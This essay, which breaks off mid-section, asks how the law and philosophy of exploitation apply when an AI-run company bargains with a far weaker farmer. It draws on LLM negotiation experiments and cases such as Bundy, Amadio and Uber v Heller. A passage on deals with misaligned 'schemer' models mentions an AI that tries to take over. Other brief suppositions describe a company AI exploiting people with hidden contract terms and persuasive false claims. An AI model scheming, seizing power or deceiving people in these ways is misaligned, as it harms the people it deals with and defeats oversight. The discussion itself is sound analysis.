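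The results are much weaker evidence that better models don't bargain better. When a model bargains with its own copy, an improvement helps both sides equally, so the price needn't change. The four OpenAI models were also all small, so the comparison covered only a narrow range of ability. To test whether a more skilled model gets better prices, researchers have to put unequal models on opposite sides. Anthropic did this, as did Zhu and colleagues, and the stronger model usually got the better price.

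Liang and Xu found that a model with greater general ability can still bargain worse than its rivals from another company. Their results also suggest that models sometimes respond to leverage. They gave each agent a formula showing how much it would lose with every round of delay. The levels of patience they assigned to the agents accounted for about 90 percent of the variation in the split that the experiment was designed to produce. Models may use an advantage when they are given it in numbers, but fail to work out for themselves what a good outside option is worth.

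Instructions mattered a great deal in the MIT competition, but in Project Deal, telling an agent to bargain aggressively had no significant effect on its prices once Anthropic allowed for those users' higher asking prices. Every agent in the MIT competition ran on the same model, GPT-4o-mini, so the differences between agents came from their instructions, which competitors had time to test and refine. Anthropic's employees made only a few remarks in a short interview. A casual request to "negotiate hard" probably can't make up for a weaker model, but careful instructions may still help.

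### Why none of this tests an extreme gap

Opus 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 came from the same company and generation, and both could follow the conversation, do the arithmetic and understand what a bicycle is for. Zhu and colleagues tested a wider gap by comparing Qwen models with between 0.5 billion and 32 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that make up a model. The larger models got better deals, but weak models often lost by ignoring a budget or haggling pointlessly after the other side had named its final price. A competent farmer would make few such mistakes, so we can't infer from this trend how much the farmer would lose to a superintelligence.

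The experiments also limit how much a superintelligence could gain in them. In the Osaka game, the players bargained only over points and their outside options were fixed, so even a perfect player could do little more than find the lowest offer that people would accept. The AI couldn't buy up anyone's customers, find lithium or write a contract with 400 clauses. Those methods would probably give a superintelligence its biggest advantage over the farmer.

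The general-purpose models in these experiments won far less than a more skilled bargainer could have. In *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (Qian, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), groups of three traded colored chips that were worth different amounts to different players. In the medium-difficulty version, people captured 59 percent of the possible gain and GPT-4o captured 62 percent. Agents that the researchers had programmed specifically for the game captured 74 to 80 percent, depending on the version. The researchers never mixed people and AI in the same group, so nobody knows how much those agents would have taken from people.

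A very large gap might also be hard to detect. Anthropic knew that Haiku's users had done worse because it could compare sales of the same items across parallel markets. The farmer will sell the farm only once, so there will be no parallel sale to compare. If only the company's AI can work out what the land is worth, a researcher who studies the sale may know no better than the farmer how much the farmer lost.

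## Can a deal that benefits both sides still be exploitation?

Suppose the farmer's crops fail, and the family will starve unless the farmer sells the land. They need at least $20,000 to feed themselves until they find other work, so the farmer's reservation price falls to $20,000. The company is the only buyer and still values the land at $1,000,000. It offers $25,000. At that price, the farmer would gain $5,000 and the company would gain $975,000.

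Many people would call this exploitation, which means taking unfair advantage of someone. But it is hard to say what the company has done wrong if it had no duty to come to the valley at all. Its offer leaves the farmer better off than if it had stayed away, and the farmer accepts.

This reasoning rests on a principle called the non-worseness claim. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Exploitation* (2001) explains it, if A has a right not to deal with B at all, then dealing with B can't be morally worse than not dealing with B, provided that both gain, both consent and the deal harms nobody else. Someone who accepts this claim could conclude either that the $25,000 offer is innocent or that ignoring a starving farmer is as bad as exploiting one, so the claim alone doesn't show that the company did nothing wrong.

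The usual test case is a rescue. In a version from *Exploitation* by the political philosopher Vrousalis (2018), A finds B in a pit and could easily get B out, but will do it only if B agrees to pay a million euros or to work in A's sweatshop. Vrousalis thinks this is as clear a case of exploitation as any.

### Was the price unfair?

One reply is that the non-worseness claim relies on the wrong comparison. B is better off than if A had walked past, but worse off than if A had asked for a fair price. However, it is difficult to say what a fair price is.

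Judging fairness by whether a deal splits the surplus equally gives a strange result when a life is at stake. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a hiker dying of thirst who pays $1,000 for a bottle of water that is worth almost nothing to the seller. If the hiker would have paid $1 million to stay alive, the hiker gets 99.9 percent of the surplus and, by this standard, is exploiting the seller.

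In 1996, Alan Wertheimer proposed instead that the fair price is what the good would sell for in a hypothetical competitive market, where neither side can profit from the other's ignorance or special weakness. This works well in the hiker's case, because with many sellers around, water would cost a dollar or two however thirsty the hiker was.

But a competitive price can be unreasonable for the stronger side. Guzmán and Munger consider a ship with a spare anchor that meets another ship that has lost all of its anchors. If the first ship sells its spare at the port price, it sails on without a spare and gets nothing for the extra risk. They also point out that whenever a trade has a surplus to divide, the buyer values this seller's good above any substitute. A rule that allows only one price would therefore ban haggling in every trade that has a surplus to divide.

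Vrousalis objects that a competitive price can also be exploitative. He imagines a society with many women and few men, in which women work long hours raising children while men work little and earn high salaries. Every market is competitive, but the men still seem to exploit the women.

### Locke's anchor

The case of the anchor comes from "Venditio", a short set of notes by the English philosopher John Locke. Locke accepted high prices in a competitive market, even during a famine. He thought a merchant could fairly charge 20 shillings a bushel for grain in starving Dunkirk and 5 shillings in Ostend, twenty miles away, if he charged everyone in Dunkirk the same. But he thought a captain with a spare anchor had to charge a ship in distress the same price as any other ship.

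In another of Locke's cases, as Guzmán and Munger retell it, a man who urgently needs a horse would pay £70 for one that its owner values at £40. They read Locke as saying that the just price is £40, which gives the buyer the whole £30 gain from the trade. They think this rule is right in extreme cases but that it would make ordinary bargaining immoral.

Their own solution is an imagined negotiation. The stronger side pretends that the weaker side has a better outside option, just good enough that the stronger side's bargaining power is no longer unconscionable. The stronger side may then bargain as hard as it likes. If the outside option would have to improve by the whole surplus to meet that standard, the stronger side has to give up the whole surplus, but it never has to trade at a loss.

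### Is the wrong domination?

Vrousalis (2013), in *Exploitation, Vulnerability, and Social Domination*, thinks that A exploits B by using power over B to get richer, and that looking for the right price misses the point. On his account, one way B can be vulnerable to A is by needing something that only A can provide and that A is free to withhold. It doesn't matter how B came to need it. If B is stuck in a pit, A shouldn't use B's helplessness to make money, even if B turned down cheap insurance against falling into pits or got into the pit deliberately.

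Surgeons also profit from people who badly need them. Vrousalis replies that a good surgeon helps patients act for the sake of their health, a reason that doesn't depend on the surgeon's power. A gets B to sign the sweatshop contract only because A controls the way out.

The philosopher Richard Arneson objects that someone who sells a sandwich to a hungry customer also profits from the customer's vulnerability, and that it is hard to see anything wrong with this unless the price is unfair. Vrousalis (2016) answers that if exploitation depended entirely on unfairness, the concept would be trivial. That is a reason to want "exploitation" to mean something other than unfairness, but it doesn't show what is wrong with selling the sandwich at a fair price.

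Domination explains why even a generous superintelligence might be worrying, but it is less useful for judging a single purchase. Even if the company raises its offer, it can't stop being far more powerful than the farmer.

### May the stronger side walk away?

Others reject the assumption that A is free to ignore B. A can get B out of the pit with almost no effort, so most people would say that A has to help. If leaving B there would be wrong, then a deal that is merely better than leaving B there may be wrong too. Guzmán and Munger similarly hold that when one side has unconscionable bargaining power and both could gain from a trade, the stronger side must trade if the weaker side asks. On their view, it would be wrong for the ship with the spare anchor to refuse to trade and sail away.

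This is less convincing for the farm. A duty to feed a starving family isn't obviously a duty to buy its land. It would also be odd to blame every company that never came near the valley. *Exploitation as a Path to Development* (Barnes 2013) describes how defenders of sweatshops use the non-worseness claim, arguing that the jobs are better for workers than neglect. Few people think a firm does wrong just by hiring nobody in a poor country.

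But a company that has no duty to trade with someone can still wrong them by the terms it offers. Suppose an employer, who doesn't have to hire anyone, hires two people for the same job and pays one of them half as much because of her race. She agreed to the wage and is better off than if the employer had hired nobody, but the employer has still wronged her. A defender of the non-worseness claim could say that racial discrimination is a special kind of wrong, but they would then have to explain why taking advantage of hunger isn't one too.

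### A fair price for the farm

The accounts give very different prices for the starving farmer's land.

| Account | Fair price |
|---|---|
| Non-worseness claim | Any price from $20,000 to $1,000,000 is at least as good as no sale |
| Equal split | $510,000 |
| Wertheimer | About $200,000 or nearly $1,000,000, depending on the imagined market |
| Locke, as Guzmán and Munger read him | $1,000,000 |
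| Guzmán and Munger | A minimum between $20,000 and $1,000,000, depending on the observer |
| Vrousalis | None |

The equal split partly rewards the company for the farmer's hunger. If the farmer could still live off the land and valued it at $200,000, an equal split would set the price at $600,000 instead of $510,000. The mathematician John Nash's bargaining solution, which maximizes the product of the two sides' gains, can make this worse. It gives the same $510,000 if every extra dollar matters equally to the farmer. But if each doubling of the price matters equally, as it might to someone with nothing, it gives only about $276,000.

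Wertheimer's answer depends on who is bidding in the imagined market. If the bidders are ordinary farmers and the seller isn't starving, the land should sell for about $200,000. If several AI-run companies have equally profitable plans for the land, they will bid the price up to nearly $1,000,000. His test works for bottled water because real markets show what water usually costs. With one buyer and no market, somebody has to choose which market to imagine, and that choice largely determines the price.

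Guzmán and Munger say that Locke's rule also applies to buyers, so a buyer must pay a desperate seller everything the good is worth to the buyer. Under a more literal reading of the anchor case, the company would have to pay the hungry farmer only what it would have paid a well-fed one, which might be $300,000.

For the imagined negotiation, let m be the worst outside option that an observer would consider fair for the weaker side. If the farmer owns nothing but the land, the lowest just price is m, but never less than $20,000 or more than $1,000,000. In their anchor example, Guzmán and Munger use

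m = βD

where D is again the value of the stronger side's outside option and β, between 0 and 1, measures how much the observer dislikes disparity. If the company is worth $1 trillion without the deal, the offer of $25,000 is just only if β is no more than one in 40 million. Once β reaches one in a million, the company has to pay the full $1,000,000.

The company's size almost entirely determines the result, as it does with the threshold for unconscionable power. Suppose m depended only on need, and a farmer with a working farm worth $200,000 counted as not desperate. The company would then have to pay at least $200,000 and could negotiate from there, so it could profit from using the land better but not from the farmer's need.

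People can criticize the offer without agreeing on the fair price. An equal split, either version of Wertheimer's market, and both readings of Locke give a fair price of $200,000 or more.

### Should anyone stop the sale?

In *A Libertarian Mungerfesto, Part III*, published by Bleeding Heart Libertarians, Munger quotes the philosopher Matt Zwolinski's version of the non-worseness claim, which holds that a mutually beneficial deal "cannot be seriously wrong" even if its terms are unfair. But Zwolinski has also written that demanding a stranded traveler's entire net worth in return for a rescue is wrongful exploitation.

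Munger still argues mainly that a ban leaves the weaker side with a worse alternative, in this case starvation. He adds that people who refuse to buy from sweatshops feel better about themselves while the workers lose their jobs.

But a deal can be wrong even if no one is entitled to prevent it. Faraci defends this position about low wages in *Wage Exploitation and the Nonworseness Claim* (2019). An outsider could tell the company that it should be ashamed of offering $25,000 and still let the farmer accept.

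A government could also regulate the price. If the law set a minimum of $200,000, the company would still gain $800,000, so it would probably buy. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that this works against a monopolist but not in a highly competitive market, where the stronger side has no spare profit to give up.

Munger worries that such rules will drive the stronger side away. He returns to the whaling ship *Richmond*, whose rescuers bought its oil for almost nothing before a court set the sale aside. If other captains know that courts will enforce only a standard salvage fee, they may decide that a rescue near dangerous rocks isn't worth the risk. The stranded captain might gladly pay more, but a court wouldn't uphold his promise to do so. Locke had a similar worry about Dunkirk. If officials underestimated the merchants' costs and set the price of grain too low, the merchants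 would stop bringing it.

This is a serious problem when the stronger side knows far more than the regulator. The company could claim that the land is worth only $150,000 to it and threaten to build in the next valley. The regulator will set the minimum too low if it wrongly believes the claim, but if it wrongly dismisses the claim, the farmer may lose the only buyer.

The government can avoid the problem by helping the farmer directly. If it feeds the family until the next harvest, the farmer's reservation price returns to $200,000, and the company has to offer at least that much. The government doesn't need to know what the company plans to do with the land.

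### Exploited but willing

Most accounts allow that an exploited person may have given valid consent. Vrousalis gives the example of Charlotte, who loves Werther and gives him everything she has. He doesn't love her, but he enjoys the attention, accepts her gifts and never discourages her. She knows what she is doing and nobody is forcing her, but he is still exploiting her.

In an example Vrousalis adapts from the economist John Roemer, two landowners can both live decently without working. One has better land and offers the other a job on it, which leaves the worker slightly richer and the employer much richer. The worker could comfortably refuse but accepts. Roemer and Vrousalis both call this exploitation. Under Olsaretti's test, the worker's choice would count as voluntary because the worker has an acceptable alternative.

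A sale can also be non-voluntary without being exploitative. If the starving farmer sells for $900,000, the sale is still non-voluntary on Olsaretti's account, because the farmer sells to avoid starvation. Few people would say the company exploited the farmer at that price.

*Exploitation's Grounding Problem* argues that consent is probably valid in many standard cases of exploitation, and that if valid consent makes an action permissible, those cases aren't wrong at all. But it is doubtful that valid consent is enough to make them permissible. The underpaid employee gave her employer permission to employ her, but that didn't make it fair to pay her less because of her race.

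Whether a sale was voluntary is therefore a separate question from whether it was exploitative, and the answers affect what the company owes. If the farmer's consent was valid but the price was unfair, the company owes the farmer more money. If the consent was invalid, the farmer may have a claim to the land itself.

### When people are the stronger side

A version of the puzzle arises when people have the power and an AI has no acceptable alternative. Some researchers want developers to make deals with AI systems that may be misaligned, meaning they have goals their developers didn't intend. Redwood Research's *Making deals with early schemers* imagines an early misaligned model that never tries to take over, followed by a more capable one that does. It suggests that a deal with the early model could have revealed its misalignment or obtained useful safety work from it. Transformer's *Making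 deals with AI sounds crazy. Is it?* notes that chatbots already do what people ask without extra reward, but that misaligned AIs might do certain things only if rewarded.

Kokotajlo (2024) proposed promising to treat certain advanced AIs more like employees than property. His first reason was consent, since such systems might soon be moral patients, beings whose interests matter for their own sake. His second was that a misaligned AI would then have an alternative to becoming an adversary.

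If AIs are moral patients, a developer who offers one a tiny reward might appeal to the non-worseness claim, because the AI agrees and does better than it would with no deal. But the claim depends on the stronger side having a right to leave the weaker side as it would be with no deal. The developer creates the AI and decides what happens if it refuses, including whether to retrain it, delete it or make it work for nothing. That makes the developer more like Nozick's slave owner, who offers to skip a beating he was going to give, than like a passerby at the pit.

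## How courts treat bargains between unequal parties

Courts will usually refuse to undo a sale of land because the farmer who sold it regrets it. Judges don't normally ask whether a price was fair. In *Lloyds Bank Ltd v Bundy* (1974), decided by the Court of Appeal of England and Wales, Lord Denning gave the example of a homeless man who agrees to a high rent "just to get a roof over his head". Denning said the courts will hold the man to the agreement and any help has to come from Parliament.

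One reason is that people plan around contracts. If a court took back a farm because the price looked low, the next buyer in the valley would be more cautious and probably offer less. Another is that the two sides of a bargain are rarely equal. Lord Justice Dillon pointed out in 1985 that anyone who wants a mortgage has to take or leave the lender's terms, and that sellers are in a stronger position than buyers when houses are scarce.

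McKendrick's *Contract Law* describes a garage that could raise money only from Total, the oil company that already supplied its petrol. Total paid £35,000 for a 51-year lease of the site and rented it back to the garage's directors for £2,250 a year, on condition that they bought all their petrol from Total. Their solicitor told them not to sign, but they signed because Total refused to change the terms and they had no alternative. The court upheld the deal because Total hadn't behaved oppressively. By the same reasoning, a court could hold a farmer to a deal with the company whose canal he depends on, even if he had no alternative.

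There are exceptions, and a judge can test for them by first asking whether the stronger side lied, or made an illegitimate threat that left the weaker side no practical choice. If not, the judge can ask whether the weaker side trusted the stronger side, whether it was unusually vulnerable, how one-sided the terms are, and whether it was able to make a contract at all.

### Did the weaker side trust the stronger?

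Undue influence is a legal ground for setting aside a deal that someone obtained by abusing a relationship of trust or dependence. Moore (2018), in *Why Does Lord Denning's Lead Balloon Intrigue Us Still?*, describes two ways to prove it. One is to prove actual undue influence, by showing directly that the stronger party abused the relationship to get the weaker party's agreement. Subtle manipulation can be enough, even without pressure, and so can failing to free the weaker party from relying too heavily on the stronger one.

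In cases of presumed undue influence, the weaker side only has to show that there was a relationship of trust or dependence and that the deal is odd enough to "call for explanation". The stronger side then has to prove that it didn't get the deal through its influence. Courts assume such a relationship between a solicitor and a client, or a spiritual adviser and a follower. In other cases the weaker side has to prove the relationship, and a bank's customers usually can't.

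In 1974, the English Court of Appeal set aside a guarantee that Herbert Bundy had given his bank, along with the charge on his home that secured it. Bundy was an elderly farmer whose only asset was the home, worth about £10,000, and he had already mortgaged much of it to support his son's failing company. In December 1969 a new assistant bank manager, Mr. Head, came to the house with forms that would raise the total charge to £11,000. Bundy signed on the spot, although he had taken advice from his solicitor before signing similar papers seven months earlier. The bank didn't promise to keep lending to the company, which collapsed within months.

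Head said at the trial that he thought Bundy had "relied on me implicitly to advise him". The court canceled the charge, although nobody thought Head was dishonest. Sir Eric Sachs held that the bank had to make sure Bundy reached an independent and informed judgment, for example by insisting that he take outside advice. The bank could not defend the charge by arguing that Bundy might have signed anyway. Head being new to the account did not help the bank either, because the relevant knowledge was the bank's.

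In *Royal Bank of Scotland v. Etridge* (2001), the House of Lords set out what a solicitor's advice must achieve. Most of the eight linked appeals concerned wives who had mortgaged the family home to secure their husbands' business debts. A lender in that position must ask the wife which solicitor she wants and tell her that the solicitor will have to confirm in writing that they have explained the deal. According to Estates Gazette, the solicitor must try to make sure she understands the nature and effect of the transaction. The solicitor doesn't normally have to approve of it, and the wife remains free to make a bad decision.

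Mishcon de Reya's *Undue influence and joint borrowers* (2025) notes that lenders in England have worked with these rules for almost 25 years. The House of Lords itself recognized a limit to the rules, which is that someone can understand a deal perfectly and still be acting under another person's influence. Advice does more to remedy ignorance than dependence, and it can remedy ignorance only if the adviser understands the deal.

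### Was the weaker side at a special disadvantage?

A stranger can also take unfair advantage of someone. In *Fry v. Lane* (1888), which McKendrick reprints, a laundryman and his brother, who worked for a plumber, sold their shares of a future inheritance for £170 and £270. An actuary put the laundryman's share at £475. The only solicitor involved was inexperienced and also acted for the buyer. The judge set aside both sales because the sellers were "poor and ignorant", the prices were much too low, and neither brother had independent advice. In such a case the buyer must prove the purchase was fair, just and reasonable.

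Eighty years later, a court applied the same rule to a telephonist who had given up her half of the marital home for almost nothing. The judge accepted that a good telephonist needs considerable skill, but he measured her ability against the transaction and thought she counted as "ignorant" about transferring property.

The best-known modern case is Australian. Mr. and Mrs. Amadio were Italian immigrants in their seventies with limited English, according to the Federal Court of Australia's *Unconscionability*. Their son's company owed money to his bank, and the bank manager brought a mortgage to their house for them to sign. Australian Contract Law's *Commercial Bank of Australia v Amadio* adds that he didn't explain the document. They thought their liability was capped at $50,000, but it was unlimited. They also didn't know about their son's finances, though the bank did.

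In 1983 the High Court of Australia set the mortgage aside. Justice Mason said that a court can step in when one party is at a "special disadvantage" and the other, knowing this or having reason to suspect it, takes unfair advantage. He used the word "special" to make clear that an ordinary difference in bargaining power isn't enough.

English courts have required worse conduct from the stronger side before they will set a bargain aside. In *Portman Building Society v. Dusangh* (2000), an elderly man who couldn't read and had a low income mortgaged his home so that his son could buy a supermarket. The business failed, and the court let the lender enforce the mortgage. It thought the deal was unwise, but found nothing "morally reprehensible" in the behavior of the son or the lender. The father's weaknesses were much like the Amadios', so the outcome depends heavily on what the judge thinks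 of the stronger side's conduct.

### Was the contract unconscionable?

American courts usually divide unconscionability into two parts. The procedural part concerns how the parties made the deal, including whether the weaker side could negotiate or understand the terms. The substantive part concerns how one-sided the terms are. Courts generally look for both. *Sliding Scales of Justice?* is about California's approach, in which a very strong showing on one part can make up for a weak showing on the other.

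The classic case is *Williams v. Walker-Thomas Furniture Co.* (1965), decided by the U.S. Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit. Between 1957 and 1962, Ora Lee Williams bought household goods on installments from a store in Washington. The printed contract spread each payment over everything she had bought, so she would own nothing outright until she had paid for all of it. By 1962 she had paid her debt down to $164, but then she bought a stereo that raised it to $678. The store knew she was living on $218 a month from the government because the figure was on the back of the contract. When she missed her payments, the store sued to take back everything she had bought since 1957.

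Two lower courts sided with the store. The appeals court reversed them, holding that courts may refuse to enforce a contract if one party had no "meaningful choice" and the terms unreasonably favor the other. It sent the case back for evidence about how the store had made the sale and what Williams could have understood, without deciding whether this contract was unconscionable.

The unconscionability defense succeeds less often than the fame of the case suggests. *Consumer Protection and the Illusory Promise of the Unconscionability Defense* argues that judges typically enforce printed clauses excusing a company from liability when they use unconscionability as the test.

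The Supreme Court of Canada has gone further to help the weaker side. David Heller delivered food in Toronto through Uber's app. To use it, he had to accept a standard contract that sent every dispute to arbitration in the Netherlands. Starting arbitration would have cost him US$14,500, most of what he earned in a year. When he brought a class action in an Ontario court over employment standards, Uber asked that court to halt it because of the arbitration clause.

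In the Supreme Court of Canada's *Uber Technologies Inc. v. Heller* (2020), seven of the nine judges held that the clause was unconscionable. Their test requires unequal bargaining power, meaning that one side can't adequately protect its own interests when making the contract. It also requires an "improvident" bargain, meaning one that unduly advantages the stronger side or unduly disadvantages the weaker side. Girgis (2020) stresses that the terms don't have to be grossly unfair, and that the court judges them as they stood at signing.

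The majority didn't require proof that Uber had knowingly taken advantage of Heller. They thought such a rule would put the stronger side's state of mind ahead of protecting the weaker side, which is the doctrine's purpose. Their approach makes particular sense for standard contracts. A company that sends the same form to thousands of drivers may never think about any one of them, but the fee still keeps each of them out of arbitration.

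Justice Brown agreed that the clause was invalid, but only because it denied Heller access to justice. He complained that the majority had greatly expanded unconscionability without explaining its new limits. Justice Côté dissented and would have sent Heller to arbitration, as he had agreed, on condition that Uber advance the fees.

### Should unequal bargaining power be enough?

Denning thought one idea lay behind all these exceptions. In Herbert Bundy's case, he went through five groups of decisions: owners who overpaid to get their goods back, heirs who sold their expected inheritances cheaply, undue influence, undue pressure, and rescues at sea, such as one in which a tug demanded £1,000 for a rope. In each group, he said, the courts had protected people from "inequality of bargaining power".

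His full principle was narrower than that phrase. It covered someone who makes a very unfair deal without independent advice, whose bargaining power is badly weakened by need, ignorance or infirmity, and who is also under undue influence or pressure. He added that the stronger side need not have done anything wrong and might be pursuing its own interests, "unconscious of the distress" it is causing.

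The other two judges decided the case on undue influence alone. Sachs had some sympathy with Denning's idea but gave no opinion on it because neither side had argued it.

The rejection came in the House of Lords' *National Westminster Bank Plc v Morgan* (1985). Janet Morgan and her husband were about to lose their home to a building society. Their bank lent them the money to pay off the society, and the manager visited their home to have her sign a new mortgage. When the bank later went to court to take possession of the house, she argued that it had used undue influence. The House of Lords found that the manager had only ever been an ordinary banker to her, and that the loan, made on normal terms, had given the couple a chance to keep their home. Lord Scarman also doubted that the law needed a general principle against unequal bargaining power, since Parliament had already passed statutes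 to protect people where it thought they needed help. Scottish Legal News' *Travel agent loses Supreme Court appeal alleging lawful economic duress* reports that in the more recent Times Travel case, about the airline and the travel agency, Lord Hodge held that even a monopolist may demand onerous terms.

The main argument against Denning is that businesses need to know which contracts will stand. An earlier judgment, quoted in *Inequality of Bargaining Power*, warned that judges would have to decide in every case, as a "question of fact and degree", whether someone had used a strong position unfairly. Moore adds that inequality is the wrong thing to look for. He imagines a drowning man who grabs his rescuer's hand and threatens to pull him in unless the rescuer promises to pay. Both will die if he does, so their bargaining power is equal, but no court would enforce the promise.

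Moore also points out that Denning's full principle would make some cases harder to win, because someone who proves actual undue influence doesn't currently have to show that the terms were unfair. Moore would instead ask whether something seriously constrained the person's ability to consider the deal freely, and whether the other side went ahead even though it knew, or should have known, about the constraint.

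On the other side, the legal scholar Stephen Waddams argues that courts already examine fairness directly in cases about rescues at sea, penalties and deposits, and that there is no principled reason to do so only in those cases. Legislatures have accepted some of this argument. Paterson and Bant observe that the idea of unequal bargaining power has been most influential in consumer law, though a farmer selling land to a company is unlikely to count as a consumer.

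The argument from certainty is persuasive when both parties are shipping companies with lawyers, but it is weaker when one side is a superintelligence. The clearer a rule is, the easier it would be for the company's AI to design a contract that stops just short of breaking it. A vague standard is harder to get around, although the AI might also predict how judges will apply it much better than the farmer could.

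### Could everyone be a child?

Children get much stronger protection than adults. They can cancel most contracts they make, while the adult on the other side has to keep the bargain. But children do have to pay a reasonable price for necessities such as food and clothing. An adult can escape a contract for lack of capacity only in unusual circumstances, for example if dementia prevented them from understanding it. In England, the other side must usually also have had reason to know that the person couldn't understand the contract.

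Under these rules, a person's capacity to make a contract doesn't depend on how able the other party is. A seventeen-year-old can cancel a contract with a shopkeeper even if he is much smarter than the shopkeeper, and an ordinary forty-year-old can't cancel one just because the other party is a genius. A fixed age is easy to apply, and it does little harm when adults' abilities differ within limits. But the gap between the farmer and a superintelligence could be wider than the gap between a ten-year-old and an adult, and the law already lets the ten-year-old cancel.

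Suppose the law let people cancel any contract with a party if the gap in capability was wider than that between an adult and a ten-year-old. The farmer could then cancel every contract with the company, including a cash sale at $900,000. Like a shop dealing with a child, the company would trade for cash on the spot, refuse to deal, or insist that someone more capable sign as well. It wouldn't build a mine on land that the farmer could take back.

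Three kinds of contract might still stand. People would still have to pay a reasonable price for necessities. Small exchanges would mostly stand because neither side would bother to reverse them. And the law could enforce larger deals if a representative as capable as the company's AI had approved them for the farmer. Without such representatives, people could not make binding loans, leases or land sales with AI-run companies, and those deals may produce most of the gains from trade. The rule would also need a way to measure ability, and a company could try to avoid it by having a weaker AI sign the contract.

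It seems better to measure a person's ability against the contract, as the judge did with the telephonist. English courts already do this for adults with impaired minds, who may be able to buy groceries but not to mortgage a house. The farmer could then make a binding sale for $300,000 in cash, because anyone can understand it. The contract with 400 clauses would not bind the farmer, or anybody else who couldn't follow it. This test wouldn't help a farmer who understood the sale but didn't know about the lithium.

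### When an AI makes the contract

Existing law mostly treats an AI system as a tool of whoever uses it. Hoffman, in *Agentic...Zombies?* (2026), cites a uniform statute, adopted in 49 American states, that lets electronic agents form a contract even if no person knew what the agents were doing or reviewed the terms. So neither the farmer nor the company could escape a deal just because their AI agents had made it. A Canadian tribunal took a similar view when Air Canada's chatbot promised a customer a refund that the airline's policy didn't allow. The airline argued that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions, but the tribunal made Air Canada pay.

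Hoffman is replying to an article by James Toomey, who teaches contract law at Iowa. Toomey imagines one language model offering 1,000 widgets for $1,000 and another accepting. He thinks enforcing this apparent contract would be absurd, because the models may not mean anything by their words and the usual reasons for enforcing promises, such as respect for people's autonomy, concern people's minds. He would still enforce an agreement between two people to accept whatever a model decides.

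Hoffman agrees about the widgets but thinks real disputes will fall in between, where people have authorized an agent but not the particular deal. In one of his examples, a company's purchasing agent makes 12,000 deals over a weekend, and a configuration error makes it accept a clause that shifts liability onto the company. On Monday the staff take delivery and pay the bills as usual. Under the ordinary rules of agency, a company that knowingly accepts the benefit of a deal can become bound by terms it never saw.

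This analysis is more useful, since few people will go to court over two chatbots that nobody was using. Hoffman also warns that if "my agent did it" were a good defense, companies would deploy agents more recklessly. Vaughn reports in *AAA Warns Existing Law Cannot Handle Agent Commerce* that the American Arbitration Association, in a 2026 paper, called existing contract and agency law ill-equipped for autonomous agents.

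It is harder to say whether a company knows something when only its AI has learned it. This matters under the Australian rule, which requires that the stronger side at least had reason to suspect the other's weakness. Suppose the AI infers from the farmer's questions that the farmer has misread clause 12, and no employee sees the conversation. Singapore's Court of Appeal faced a simpler version in *Quoine v. B2C2* (2020), after trading programs exchanged cryptocurrencies at about 250 times the market rate. The court looked at what the programmer had known and let the trades stand. But the programmers of a modern AI would know nothing about this farmer. Sachs's approach in Bundy's case suggests a better answer, which is to count what the AI learned as the company's knowledge. The Canadian test avoids the problem because it doesn't require knowledge.

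### Judging the farmer's sale

The doctrine of undue influence would protect the farmer best if the company's AI had done the farm's accounts for five years and then advised selling. The farmer would then trust the AI as Bundy trusted his bank, and a price of $300,000 for land with lithium under it calls for explanation, so the company would have to show that the farmer had made an independent and informed decision. But no human solicitor could explain the real effect of the 400 clauses, so an honest one couldn't give the confirmation that lenders ask for under *Etridge*. If no customer could get that confirmation, every complicated contract with a trusted AI would be open to challenge. The doctrine wouldn't apply if the farmer had no prior relationship with the AI, however far its abilities exceeded the farmer's.

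A rule about special disadvantage has the opposite weakness. The Amadios stood out from the bank's other customers because of their age and limited English. But if no human could follow a contract, a farmer who can't follow it has no special disadvantage compared with other people. A judge could reply that the disadvantage only has to be special in relation to the company, but then everyone who dealt with the company would have a special disadvantage.

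The Canadian test fits the farmer's position better. The blog post *Unconscionable* (2020) explains that unequal bargaining power can include "cognitive asymmetry", where only one side can appreciate the full impact of the terms. Every deal with a superintelligence would meet that part of the test, so the decision would depend entirely on whether the bargain was improvident. A judge could easily find that $25,000 for a starving farmer's land was improvident. The $200,001 offer is harder to judge, because courts tend to compare a price with the market, and no one else would pay more for the land as farmland. For the 400 clauses, the judge would have to work out how the next thirty years of water bills and crop choices looked on the day of signing, which only the company's AI may be able to do.

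The rule from *Fry v. Lane* could help here, because it makes the buyer prove that the deal was fair. If judges applied it to contracts that no human can follow, the company would have to show that the 400 clauses contained no trap, so the judges wouldn't have to find one. That would give the company a good reason to write two pages instead. But its AI would probably prepare the argument that the contract was fair, and people who argued with persuasive AI models in experiments were poor at noticing when the models' claims were false.

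## Repairing the bargain: duties of loyalty and AI representatives

Courts mostly deal with a bad bargain after the two sides have made it. To prevent one, the law could require the company to serve the farmer's interests, or the farmer could get a representative about as capable as the company's AI.

### What a fiduciary owes

A fiduciary duty is a legal duty to act loyally in another person's interest rather than one's own. Lawyers owe one to their clients, doctors to their patients, and trustees to the people whose property they manage. Benthall and Shekman's *Designing Fiduciary Artificial Intelligence* (2023) gives two common justifications for it: clients put themselves in the power of someone who knows more than they do, and no contract could list everything the expert ought to do for them. The duty covers what a contract leaves out by letting a court judge afterwards whether the expert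 was loyal and careful.

The rules on conflicts of interest are strict. Lange (2026), in *AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation*, gives the example of a trustee who invests the trust's money in a venture that she personally profits from. She has broken her duty even if the venture succeeds, because the wrong is making the decision while her own interests conflict with that duty. A fiduciary who wants to trade with the client usually needs the client's fully informed consent, so a trustee who wanted to buy the trust's land would usually have to disclose the lithium. Courts sometimes accept proof that the deal was fair instead.

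A buyer's interests conflict with the seller's by definition. Lange explains that a fiduciary must eliminate a conflict if possible, or else keep it from affecting its judgment. If neither is possible, the fiduciary must stop the conflicted activity. The company can't eliminate its interest in a low price while it is buying the land for itself. If it put the farmer first, it would reveal the lithium, admit that the land was worth $1,000,000 to it, and offer nearly that much. A duty of loyalty would turn the buyer into the farmer's agent, bargaining against itself, and most buyers would rather not buy on those terms.

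The duty makes more sense where the farmer already trusts the company. According to Lange, a company owes this duty if its words or conduct have led people to believe it will look after their interests, and they have good reason to count on this. A company that only makes an offer has given no such assurance. But Lange thinks the developer of a general-purpose assistant owes the duty once someone has used the assistant for months, customized it and trusted it with personal information. If the company's AI has done the farmer's accounts for five years, the company could advise the farmer or buy the farm, but not both without the farmer's fully informed consent. This rule would be stricter than the doctrine of undue influence, and a court could apply it without working out what the AI said to the farmer.

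### Loyalty to users and to shareholders

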